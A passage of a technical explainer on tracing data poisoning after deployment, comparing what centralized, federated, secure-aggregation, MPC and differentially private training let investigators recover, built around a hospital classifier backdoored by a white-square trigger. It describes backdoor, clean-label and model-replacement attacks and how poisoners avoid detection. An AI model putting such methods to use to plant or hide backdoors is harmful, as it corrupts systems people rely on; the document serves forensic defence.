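# Tracing data poisoning after the fact in centralized and federated training

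## Data poisoning and the task of an investigation

In a data poisoning attack, someone puts manipulated examples into a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, at least on some inputs. The attack is possible because few organisations produce all their own training data. They buy it, scrape it from the web or pool it with partners, and anyone who supplies or handles the data can tamper with it. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which just 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a large language model.

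Operators often discover data poisoning only after a model has passed its tests and gone into use, when it makes an error that looks deliberate. They then try to find which data, or which contributor, caused the error. Researchers call this work poison forensics, or traceback.

Suppose five hospitals, each with 4,000 labelled chest scans, together train a classifier to sort scans into "healthy" and "diseased". It does well on test scans and the hospitals start to use it. Some months later, a radiologist notices that the classifier has labelled a scan "healthy" although the tumour is plainly visible. The scan has a small white square in one corner. Someone at hospital 3 had added the same square to 400 training scans of diseased patients and changed their labels to "healthy". Nobody outside that hospital knows this, so the investigators have only the scan and the classifier's wrong answer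 to work from.

### How poison gets into a model

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $w$. For a scan $x$ with label $y$, the loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ measures how badly the model does. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Training by gradient descent moves the parameters a small step the other way, over and over:

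$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t} \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch of examples for step $t$, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In centralized training, the five hospitals send their scans to one operator, who pools all 20,000 and repeats this step many thousands of times. The poisoned scans enter the sum like any others. Most features of a poisoned scan look like disease, and the model learns from thousands of correctly labeled scans to classify them as disease. Only the square reliably accompanies the false label, so the model learns to read the square as "healthy".

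Federated training leaves the scans where they are. Each hospital is a client, a participant that trains on its own data, and a central server coordinates them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe one round as follows. The server sends the current model $w_t$ to the clients. Client $i$ trains it further on local data and arrives at a local model $w_t^{(i)}$. It sends back the difference, $g_t^{(i)} = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$, which is its update. The server then combines the updates of all $n$ clients:

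$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{Agg}\big(g_t^{(1)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate for the round and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the aggregation rule. The most common rule, federated averaging, takes the mean. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that weights each client by its share of the data. With five hospitals of equal size, both versions give each hospital a weight of one fifth.

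Averaging dilutes poison without removing it. As a great simplification, suppose that a single parameter governs how strongly a white square counts towards "healthy". The four honest hospitals have no scans with squares, so their updates leave this parameter roughly unchanged. Hospital 3's update raises it by 0.10. Averaged over the five hospitals with $\alpha_t = 1$, this raises the parameter in the global model by 0.02. The honest hospitals' updates don't reverse the increase, so after fifty such rounds the parameter has risen by 1.0.

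Federated training can run across very many personal devices or a few organisations. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard and the personalisation of Apple's Siri, where the clients are people's devices, and credit rating of small businesses at WeBank, where organisations pool what they know. A handful of hospitals can all take part in every round, and each is a known organisation with a contract and a legal department. With millions of phones, the server picks a subset each round, and a given phone may take part only once. Jia and colleagues note that malicious clients may be genuine ones that an attacker has taken over or fakes that the attacker has injected. If an investigation identifies a fake phone, little can be done beyond blocking it. Identifying a hospital as the source is more serious, and it still leaves open whether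 a member of staff or an intruder was responsible.

### Kinds of poisoning

Hospital 3's attack is data poisoning because the hospital trains on false examples but otherwise follows the protocol. In model poisoning, the client manipulates the update itself, and the result need not be one that any data would produce. For example, Hospital 3 could multiply its update by five before sending it, so that the full 0.10 remains after the server divides by five to take the average. Zhang and colleagues describe this as model replacement. The general multiplier is $n/\eta$, the number of participants divided by the server's learning rate, and they class the combination of poisoned data and a manipulated update as a hybrid attack. Scaling makes the update conspicuously large. Jia and colleagues leave the multiplier at 1 in their default experiments because the attack still succeeds and the malicious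 clients are then hard to detect during training.

The difference matters to an investigator because data poisoning leaves bad scans on a disk somewhere, while pure model poisoning may leave none, in which case a full search of the hospital's archive would find nothing.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall. One crude method is for a client to flip the sign of every number in its update, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. People tend to notice, since the model stops working. A targeted attack preserves general accuracy and changes the output only for inputs that the attacker has chosen. If the attacker targets every input that carries a certain pattern, such as the white square, the planted behaviour is a backdoor and the pattern is its trigger. Other targeted attacks need no trigger. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues,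 malicious clients label pictures of unripe bananas as cucumbers, and the finished model then gets unripe bananas wrong with no pattern added.

Most backdoor attacks change labels, so a careful reviewer can look for wrong ones. A clean-label attack keeps the labels correct. For example, Hospital 3 could have put the square on scans of healthy patients and left the labels unchanged. A reviewer would find every label correct, and the model might still learn that a square means health. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) also describes clean-label attacks without a trigger, which target one specific, unmodified input. The attacker places correctly labelled examples around the target in the model's internal representation, so that the target falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Many of these attacks work well only if the attacker knows that representation, for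 instance because the victim builds on a pretrained model whose parameters the attacker can read.

Several clients can plant a backdoor together. In the distributed backdoor attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker splits the trigger into pieces and each malicious client trains on its own piece. The whole trigger appears only later, in the input that activates the backdoor. If hospitals 2 and 3 had each planted half of the square, an investigation that named only hospital 3 would have missed hospital 2.

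### What an investigation has to answer

Most research on poisoning concerns defence during training, which is hard because a defence must spot something odd before anyone knows what the poison does. In federated training, the server can replace the mean with a more robust rule, such as the median, that limits the influence of outlying updates. Jia and colleagues found that such defences do poorly when malicious clients are numerous or when honest clients hold very different data. If hospital 4 treats only children, its honest updates may well look stranger than hospital 3's. Another defence, FLDetector, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It cannot catch data poisoning, because a client that trains faithfully on false examples is following the algorithm. Screening the data can also miss poison added later. Shan and colleagues give the example of an attacker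 who breaks into the server after the operator has checked the data and before training starts.

A forensic investigation begins after the defences have failed, so the investigator has an example of the poison's effect, which the defences lacked. Shan and colleagues define the task for centralized training. It starts from a misclassification event $(x_a, y_a)$, which is an input and the wrong label the model gave it. The investigator is the model's owner or a trusted third party, and has the model's parameters and architecture, the training pipeline and the complete training data. The investigator does not know the type of attack and has seen no other instance of it. The investigator should identify the set of training examples responsible for the event, and can then use records of where each example came from to find the supplier, or the point in the pipeline where someone broke in. In the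 hospital case, the correct set is 400 scans, all from hospital 3.

A method for tracing poisoned data should meet three requirements. It should flag very few clean examples, because its output may be used to accuse a person or a company. It should find nearly all the poisoned examples, since several parties may have acted together. It should also work on many kinds of attack without advance knowledge of which one was used. Speed matters less than it does for a defence that runs live. The method doesn't have to uncover every attack on the model, so if someone else has planted a second, unrelated backdoor, the investigation may leave it in place. The attacker is assumed to control at most half of the training data and to have no access to the rest of the pipeline, which rules out model poisoning.

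Jia and colleagues ask the same question about federated training, where the answer is a set of clients. They assume an honest server, which works from the event and from the models and client updates it stored during training. Some systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server has no individual updates to store.

The question is difficult in either setup because everything in the training data contributes a little to every output. Poisoned examples also work as a group, so removing a few of them may change nothing. Testing every possible group of examples is infeasible, because the number of subsets of 20,000 scans has more than 6,000 digits. Five hospitals allow only 31 possible groups of culprits, which is one reason the small federated case is more tractable than the large one.

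Investigators must first establish whether poisoning happened at all. A wrong prediction can also be an ordinary mistake or the result of an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model whose training was clean. The hospitals can run a simple check by pasting the same white square onto other scans of diseased patients. If the model classifies them all as healthy, an ordinary mistake is a poor explanation. Evasion also becomes less likely, because a patch that fools a clean model usually needs a carefully computed pattern, and a plain square is unlikely to work.

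### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a method performs. Suppose a method examines the 20,000 pooled scans, of which 400 are poisoned, and flags 500 as poisoned. Of those, 380 are poisoned and 120 are clean.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the accused who are guilty | 380 / 500 = 76% |
| Recall | share of the guilty whom the method accuses | 380 / 400 = 95% |
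| False positive rate | share of the innocent whom the method accuses | 120 / 19,600 = 0.6% |
| False negative rate | share of the guilty whom the method misses | 20 / 400 = 5% |

The false negative rate is one minus recall. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. Here the false positive rate is only 0.6%, yet almost a quarter of the accusations are wrong. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision falls as culprits become rarer. If 1,000 of a million phones are malicious, a method that catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1% also accuses 9,990 innocent phones, so its precision is about 9%.

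If four of five hospitals are innocent, a single false accusation is a false positive rate of 25%. If a method has a 5% chance of accusing any given innocent hospital, and the accusations are independent, it will accuse at least one of the four in about 19% of investigations.

### Real incidents

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes a real poisoning incident that was investigated. In 2020, McAfee's threat research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Many samples had arrived within a short time through VirusTotal, a platform on which security companies share suspicious files. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. Someone had fed an original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, and uploaded the variants.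 Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware, which poisoned the data that detection models learn from. The investigators identified the files and the tool, but MITRE still lists the actor as "Unknown". They started from an odd pattern in the data and compared files, rather than working back from a model's error.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four cases as real-world case studies, but two are research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets (including Wikipedia snapshots) and one on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and was producing racist messages within 16 hours. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and the entry point was clear because the poison arrived as tweets to the bot. The fourth is the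 Russian-linked Pravda network, whose links investigators found in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. They followed websites and hyperlinks rather than tracing a model's output to the documents behind it. Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution "immature and costly".

For federated training, there seems to be no publicly documented investigation of a real attack as of December 2026. The evidence on how well traceback works therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant the poison themselves and then test whether a method finds it. Jia and colleagues, for example, simulate 100 clients and by default make 20 of them malicious. Because the researchers know which clients are malicious, they can compute all four error measures, which nobody can do for the VirusTotal case, but their tests cover only attacks they thought of.

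## What the server can observe and keep in each setup

Every traceback method uses records from training, such as the training data or the clients' stored updates. Whether the five hospitals could supply either depends on how they trained their classifier and what someone kept at the time.

### Centralized training

In centralized training, the operator can see every scan and label, the order in which training used them, and the model after every step. Keeping all this for five hospitals takes little storage. At one megabyte each, the 20,000 scans take up 20 gigabytes, and each checkpoint of a classifier with 11 million four-byte parameters adds 44 megabytes. With the data and a few dozen checkpoints, an investigator can recompute the gradient of any scan at any stored step, retrain the model without hospital 3's scans, or inspect a suspicious scan directly.

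The operator will probably not keep the gradients themselves, because storing one per scan would take 880 gigabytes for every checkpoint. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) points out that the space needed grows with the number of checkpoints, the number of examples and the size of the model. Recomputing the gradients later saves the space but requires the original data, which the operator may no longer have.

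Suppose the operator had supplemented the hospitals' scans with pictures from the web. Many web datasets list only addresses and captions, so each user must download the pictures separately. The picture at an address may change after the first download, so downloading it again may not recover the one used in training. An attacker who controls the website can also serve a poisoned picture while the operator is collecting data and replace it with a harmless one afterwards, which removes the evidence unless the operator kept a copy.

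Operators also overwrite data during routine work. If a radiologist corrects labels in the master file, the corrections replace the labels the hospitals sent. Investigators who later find 400 false labels can't tell whether hospital 3 sent them or someone at the operator entered them. Training code commonly crops, rotates or recolours each scan at random just before use and discards the altered version. To regenerate it, investigators need the random seed and the same software.

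Rose and colleagues note that privacy law may require data owners to delete their data after leasing it out for training. They are writing about secure multi-party training, but an operator that pools patients' scans can face the same duty. The model then stays in use for years after its training data is deleted.

Complete data can still lack provenance, a record of who supplied each example and who has handled it since. If the operator removed the hospitals' names to protect patients and shuffled all 20,000 scans into one folder, a perfect tracing method would find the 400 poisoned scans but not which hospital sent them. A provenance record can also be wrong. When a patient moves from hospital 2 to hospital 3, both may send the same scan, and a tool that removes duplicates keeps one copy under one hospital's name.

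### Federated training with visible updates

In plain federated training the server has no scans, but it knows which client sent each update and when. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists every gradient update in every round among the things someone with full access to the server could inspect. In the hospital example, storing them is again easy, because five updates of 44 megabytes in each of 50 rounds total 11 gigabytes.

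An investigator can use these updates to work out which client pushed the model towards reading a white square as "healthy", but not how the client produced them. *OPFL* (2026) proposes a way to check clients' work because the server sees only the submitted update and can hardly tell whether a client followed the prescribed training. To learn whether hospital 3 used doctored scans or altered the update directly, someone has to search its disks and rely on the suspect to have kept the evidence.

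A server that can see updates does not necessarily keep them. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe the system that Google built for Android phones. It added up the updates in memory and wrote nothing about a round to permanent storage until the sum was complete. One advantage was that an intruder in the data centre would find no logs of individual updates to steal. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes an Apple system that did store each device's results. That system was used to evaluate and tune models, so each result contained little information. The paper treats the larger attack surface as a more pressing concern for federated training itself.

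When the clients are phones, the volume of updates is also a problem. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Japanese model for Gboard that Google's older system trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, or 19.5 million updates in total. If each update were the size of Gboard's early next-word model, which had 1.4 million parameters, they would fill about 109 terabytes.

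Even when the server keeps an update, it may have no record of who sent it. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so its 2019 system did not check users' identities. It relied on an Android feature that helps confirm that a device and its app are genuine. An investigator could have established that a suspicious update came from a real phone, but not whose phone it was.

#### Who took part, and when

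When the clients are phones, the server picks only a subset for each round. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the clients' unstable availability. Bonawitz and colleagues typically had a few hundred phones per round. Between 6% and 10% dropped out partway, so the server invited 130% of the number it needed and ignored those that reported too late. An investigator therefore needs the list of clients whose updates went into the average, because a list of invited phones would cast suspicion on some that had no effect on the model.

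Google's phones trained only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so their availability was far from random, and the number participating varied by a factor of four over a day. In the Japanese training run, the server saw 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. Only 8.5 million of them contributed, while 20.5 million never received a job and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The contributors filled 19.5 million places, an average of 2.3 rounds per phone. The server therefore has only two or three updates to compare from such a phone, compared with 50 from a hospital that takes part in every round.

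Clients or their training data may also be unavailable once the investigation starts. People replace their phones and remove apps, and Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps delete old training examples after a set time. Hospitals stay available longer than phones, but a hospital can leave the consortium or replace the computer it trained on.

### Federated training with secure aggregation

An update can reveal much about the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) mention in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes learn individual words its owner typed. Their protocol shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all that federated averaging needs.

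The core of the protocol is pairwise masking. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Take three clients whose updates are single numbers: 2, 5 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask $m_{12}=7$, clients 1 and 3 share $m_{13}=4$, and clients 2 and 3 share $m_{23}=-3$. In each pair the client with the lower number adds the mask. They send:

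$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 2 + 7 + 4 = 13\\
y_2 &= 5 - 7 + (-3) = -5\\
y_3 &= -1 - 4 - (-3) = -2
\end{aligned}
$$

The three messages add up to 6, and so do the true updates. But many other sets of updates fit the same messages, each with its own set of masks:

| Updates of clients 1, 2 and 3 | Masks $m_{12}$, $m_{13}$, $m_{23}$ | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, −1 | 7, 4, −3 | 13, −5, −2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 0 | 13, −5, −2 |
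| −1, 2, 5 | 7, 7, 0 | 13, −5, −2 |
| 100, −50, −44 | 7, −94, 52 | 13, −5, −2 |

Any three numbers that add up to 6 would fit. An investigator looking for the client with the largest update would accuse client 2 based on the first row, client 3 based on the third, and client 1 based on the last.

With small numbers like these, the last row might seem unlikely because it needs such large masks. The real protocol removes that hint by doing all arithmetic modulo a fixed number $R$, keeping only the remainder after division by $R$, and making every mask from 0 to $R-1$ equally likely. With $R=100$, the server would receive 13, 95 and 98, which add up to 206 and leave a remainder of 6. Bonawitz and colleagues state as a lemma that, given the sum, the masked messages are uniformly random, so they contain no information about individual updates except their sum. In practice, an update has millions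 of numbers, and each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, which a pseudorandom generator expands into a mask of the right length. Secrecy then depends on the generator's output being indistinguishable from true randomness.

In the hospital example, the server may see that the five updates together raised the white-square parameter by 0.10, but not whether Hospital 3 added all of it or each hospital added 0.02.

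#### When a client drops out

Some masks don't cancel if a client drops out partway through a round, before sending its update. If client 3 drops out this way, the server has only 13 and −5. These add up to 8, although the two updates add up to 7, because client 3 never cancelled the masks 4 and −3.

The protocol handles this with secret sharing, which splits a number into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. Bonawitz and colleagues use Shamir's scheme. To split the number 5 among three people so that any two can recover it, you pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line $f(x)=5+3x$. The shares are the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the line rises by 3 per step and follow it back to $f(0)=5$. Someone with only the 8 can't, because lines of every slope pass through that point, and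 each gives a different secret. A slope of 8, for example, would make the secret 0. The real scheme works with remainders modulo a large prime, and uses curves instead of lines when recovery should require more than two shares.

Before sending its masked update, each client splits the key that generates its pairwise masks into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. If client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send their shares to the server, which can then calculate the leftover masks. But if client 3's message was only late and then arrives, the server could remove the masks and compute −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, which is client 3's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and shares its seed in the same way. For any given client, the others release either the key to the pairwise masks or the seed of the private mask, never both. An investigator who later asked for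 the other secret would be asking the clients to break the protocol, and would need them to have kept their shares, which nothing requires them to do.

#### What remains

The server still has the sum for every round, the sequence of global models and the list of clients that completed each round. Investigators can paste the white square onto test scans, run them through the stored models and see in which rounds the backdoor grew. A hospital that was absent in all those rounds did not cause it. If all five attended every round, investigators cannot tell them apart from the server's records. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale from visible updates, where each client is its own group, to full secure aggregation, where all clients form a single group. Sums over smaller, overlapping groups lie in between and can reveal which client is responsible. Google's 2019 server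 also received separate sums for groups of phones, but the purpose was to limit computation, which grows with the square of a group's size.

The guarantee protects only clients that keep their updates private. If the other four hospitals had saved their updates and handed them over, the investigators could subtract them from the sum to get hospital 3's update. However, the basic protocol offers no proof that these were the updates the four hospitals had actually sent.

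Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, adapt the method to medical institutions and test it in simulations with 10, 40 and 70 clients. Each institution shares masks with a fixed number of neighbours, which keeps communication manageable. Before applying the masks, it clips its own update, scaling it down if it exceeds a fixed length. The server can't check that the institution has clipped its update. If hospital 3 multiplied its update by five, the server could observe only that the sum was larger than usual. Rajabi and Toorani explicitly state that they do not claim protection against poisoning or backdoors.

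### Training under secure multi-party computation

Under secure multi-party computation (MPC), the hospitals hand over their scans in a form that nobody can read. Each hospital, as a data owner, splits every number in its data into shares and gives one share to each of several servers, which train the model on the shares.

The example above can be extended to show how servers calculate with numbers they cannot see. Three servers hold 8, 11 and 14 as shares of 5. A second data owner splits 2 with the line $2+x$, so the servers receive 3, 4 and 5. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 11, 15 and 19. These lie on the line $7+4x$, so they are shares of 7, the correct sum, and no server has learned 5, 2 or 7. Multiplication is harder because the servers must exchange disguised messages, and training a neural network takes a vast number of multiplications. Secure aggregation is also a form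 of MPC, but it computes only sums, which makes it practical on phones.

The servers know who contributed, but everything else they handle looks like random numbers. This secrecy lasts only while too few of them collude. In the example, any two of the three servers could pool their shares and read everything. In the arrangement Rose and colleagues study, the finished model goes, still in shares, to the organisations that run the service, and the servers keep nothing once training ends. Queries are also private. The operator sees neither the scan a radiologist submits in shares nor the answer the radiologist gets back, so an investigation can start only if the radiologist reports the error.

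Although MPC hides more than secure aggregation, it can leave investigators more evidence. Under secure aggregation, a client's exact update exists only on the client's own machine, whereas MPC servers hold shares of every scan during training and of every gradient they compute from it. If the servers save some of these shares as a record, they can later run a joint computation that compares each data owner's contribution with the misclassification event and reveals only a score per owner. Rose and colleagues build such a record into training because the data owners may be unavailable later or may have deleted their data. Without it, the investigators would have to ask all five hospitals, including the guilty one, to submit the same data again.

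Under MPC, the data owners never compute an update, so if the protocol enforces its rules, they can poison the model only through their data. The investigators still can't look at that data. Rose and colleagues avoid releasing even the scores of individual examples, since these might reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

### Federated training with differential privacy

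Either form of federated training can add random noise, so that the result depends only slightly on any one contribution. Differential privacy defines "slightly". Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, give the version for a client that adds the noise itself. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $\epsilon$-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example and for every output $y$,

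$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x')=y].$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the two probabilities differ by at most 11%. At $\epsilon=1$ they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at $\epsilon=13$ by a factor of about 440,000, which is almost no restriction. A typical system meets the definition by clipping each contribution to a maximum length and adding noise in proportion to that length.

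The same inequality can cover a whole training run, with $x$ and $x'$ differing in everything that one client contributes, and it then limits what a poisoner can achieve. Suppose that, over many training runs with fresh noise, 1% of the resulting classifiers would call the radiologist's scan healthy without hospital 3's poison. At $\epsilon=1$, hospital 3 can raise that to at most 2.7%, as long as it can't evade the clipping. A server that receives individual updates can clip them itself, but under secure aggregation it normally has to rely on the clients to do it.

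Differential privacy limits the evidence in the same way. Analyzing the finished model can change the odds that hospital 3 sent poison by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. If investigators initially put the probability at 20%, independent of their views on the other hospitals, then at $\epsilon=1$ no analysis of the model alone can raise it above about 40%.

If the guarantee covers single scans rather than whole clients, the factor compounds with every scan the attacker changes. For 400 poisoned scans it becomes $e^{400\epsilon}$, so a very strict $\epsilon$ of 0.01 still allows a factor of about 55. A system can therefore protect each patient well while leaving a hospital that poisoned 400 scans exposed to tracing.

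Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with values of $\epsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. These guarantees cover whole devices and allow a tiny probability of exceeding the bound. At the lowest value, one phone can shift the odds of a given training result by a factor of up to 2.7. The factor rises to about 880,000 at the highest value, where the formal limit does little to constrain either poisoning or tracing.

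#### Local and central noise

With central noise, the server collects the updates or their sum and adds noise once, before it releases the model. The operator can see and store the exact updates unless secure aggregation hides them, while outsiders see only the model with noise added. With local noise, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the exact updates never reach the server.

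Local noise also reduces accuracy more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. If it is added once to the sum of the hospitals' updates, it stays at 0.10. If each of the five hospitals adds its own, the noise in the sum grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ to 0.22, and with 10,000 phones it would grow a hundredfold. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each client adds a little noise and secure aggregation shows the server only the noisy sum. Google used this for text selection on Android, although Daly and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

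Local noise interferes less with attribution when a client takes part often. Hospital 3 raises the white-square parameter by 0.10 in each round, and noise of the same size can hide that increase in any single update. If the server averages the updates from 50 rounds, each with fresh noise, the noise shrinks to $0.10/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.014, and the increase is easy to detect. For a phone that takes part twice, the noise shrinks only to 0.07. This is also why a client's privacy loss adds up over the rounds.

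#### Poisoning under local noise

Local noise does not reliably prevent poisoning. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 clients, two of which tried to sabotage the model by training it to increase its loss. On handwritten digits, under the LDPSGD protocol, the error rate rose from 5.24% to 84.70%, even though the malicious clients added the prescribed noise. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. When the two clients sent random vectors instead, the error rate reached only 30.94%, so the damage came mostly from the direction of the updates.

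The researchers then added Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps the updates closest to one another. When the clients' data differed enough, two malicious clients could still stop the model from converging under two of the three protocols in the study. Stronger privacy made these two protocols more vulnerable. With $\epsilon$ at about 0.75, malicious shares of 5% to 10% were enough for highly effective attacks, even with robust aggregation. This is likely because the honest updates scatter more widely, which makes a malicious one harder to distinguish.

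Noise also rules out some simple checks that a server could normally run on a single client, such as measuring the length of its update or trying its model on test data. In the third protocol, LDP-FL, each parameter arrives as one of two permitted values, so the length is uninformative and a test of the model is unreliable. The server also can't readily rerun the training to see what happens, because clients that have used up their privacy budget (the total privacy loss they accept) can't simply rejoin.

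All these attacks aimed to ruin the model, whereas Hospital 3 wants a working classifier with one planted error. The evidence on defending against that kind of attack is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, which found that both local and central noise can mitigate backdoors. The findings need not conflict, since many different changes will ruin a model but a backdoor requires a specific one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the malicious clients afterwards.

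### What deployed systems reveal to their operators

Google has published the most detail about its systems, and its operators now see less than they did. In the older Gboard system, phones computed updates and Google used secure aggregation to limit what its servers could observe. Daly and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement, in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The decryption keys go only to programs that appeared in a public log before the phone uploaded its data.

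The operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not what they contain. It also receives the noisy models that the program releases, perhaps one every ten rounds. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which sets out the underlying design, specifies that all intermediate results stay encrypted, so the operator can't store the model states between releases. To train a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used each in one or two rounds to fill 19.5 million places across all rounds.

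Parts of this design would help an investigator. The phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious phone can supply bad data but can't manipulate an update, and there is a record of which uploads each round used. But the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in the example that Daly and colleagues give. If someone reports an error six months later, the uploads may still be on a disk, but no program should be able to decrypt them. Even before the keys expire, a tracing program could run only if the public log had listed it before the phones uploaded their data. The operator may also lose access to the record of uploads, since Daly and colleagues suggest hiding it to strengthen the privacy guarantee. The new system already achieves the same typing performance with only a third of the previous privacy budget, which tightens the limit on what any one phone can contribute.

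Google uses similar technology for statistics. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in the Recorder app on Pixel phones, in which a language model inside the sealed environment answers questions about how people use AI features, and developers receive only noisy totals. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference describe the same guarantee for individual devices' data, provided the hardware works correctly, but Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. Meta's Papaya system, from 2022, also adds up phones' updates inside trusted hardware.

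### The five setups compared

The table assumes that the operator kept everything it could.

| Setup | What the server sees | What it can store | What is gone afterwards | What the remainder can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized training | Every scan, label and state of the model | Data, checkpoints and records of origin | Web pictures without a saved copy, earlier versions of changed labels, data under a duty of deletion | Which scans caused the error and, if provenance survives, who supplied them |
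| Federated, visible updates | Each participating client's update | Updates, checkpoints and participation lists | The clients' data, unless they kept it | Which client pushed the model towards the error, but not whether it used bad data or a manipulated update |
| Federated, secure aggregation | Masked updates and their sum | Sums, checkpoints and participation lists | Individual updates, unless the clients kept them | When the backdoor appeared and which clients were absent at the time |
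| MPC | Shares that look random, and who contributed | A training record in shares, if the protocol makes one | Data and gradients outside that record | Which data owner is most responsible, after a further joint computation |
| Federated, central noise | Exact updates, or their exact sum under secure aggregation | The same, plus the noisy models | For outsiders, everything except the noisy models | For the operator, the same as without noise; for outsiders, less as $\epsilon$ gets smaller |
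| Federated, local noise | Noisy updates, or their noisy sum under secure aggregation | The same, plus checkpoints | Exact updates, unless the clients kept them | Which client pushed the model towards the error, if its updates are visible and it took part in many rounds |

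## Centralized training: tracing an error to training examples

An operator who holds all the hospitals' scans can test whether a group of scans caused the error by retraining the classifier without them and checking whether the error goes away. Nobody can do that for every possible group, so traceback methods approximate the retraining. Some remove the influence of large groups of data from the trained model and check whether the error remains. Others use gradients to estimate how far each example pushed the model towards the error.

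### Clearing the innocent in groups

Shan and colleagues' Poison Forensics starts with all the training data under suspicion and clears it group by group. It relies on the model learning something from poison that it does not learn from clean examples. Removing clean examples makes poison a larger share of what remains, so the model should be at least as confident in the wrong answer as before. That confidence should fall sharply if the operator removes the poison instead.

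Let $D$ be the full training data, $D_1$ the group under test, $w$ the parameters of the deployed model and $w^-$ its parameters after forgetting $D_1$. The method treats the group as innocent if

$$\ell(x_a,y_a;w)\ \ge\ \ell(x_a,y_a;w^-).$$

The loss is measured against the wrong label $y_a$, so a low loss means that the model still makes the error. Shan and colleagues give average values for a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The loss was 0.09 in the deployed model, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent group of training examples, and 6.91 after unlearning the poison. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the wrong label.

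This test can clear a group only if the group is free of poison, or nearly so. The method therefore has to sort the data first, and it does so by computing a gradient for every training example:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(x,\mathrm{NULL};w)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes only the parameters of the model's last layer, and NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability, representing no information about $x$. The gradient describes how the last layer would have to change for the model to unlearn $x$. For a standard classifier it equals $(p-u)\,h^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $u$ is the vector of equal probabilities, and $h$ is the vector of the last layer's input features. The formula doesn't use the example's own label, which helps explain why the method can also work on clean-label attacks.

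Suppose the last layer of the hospitals' classifier receives three features, for healthy tissue, disease and a white square, and that the model is always 95% confident. For the "healthy" output, $p-u$ is then 0.45 or −0.45:

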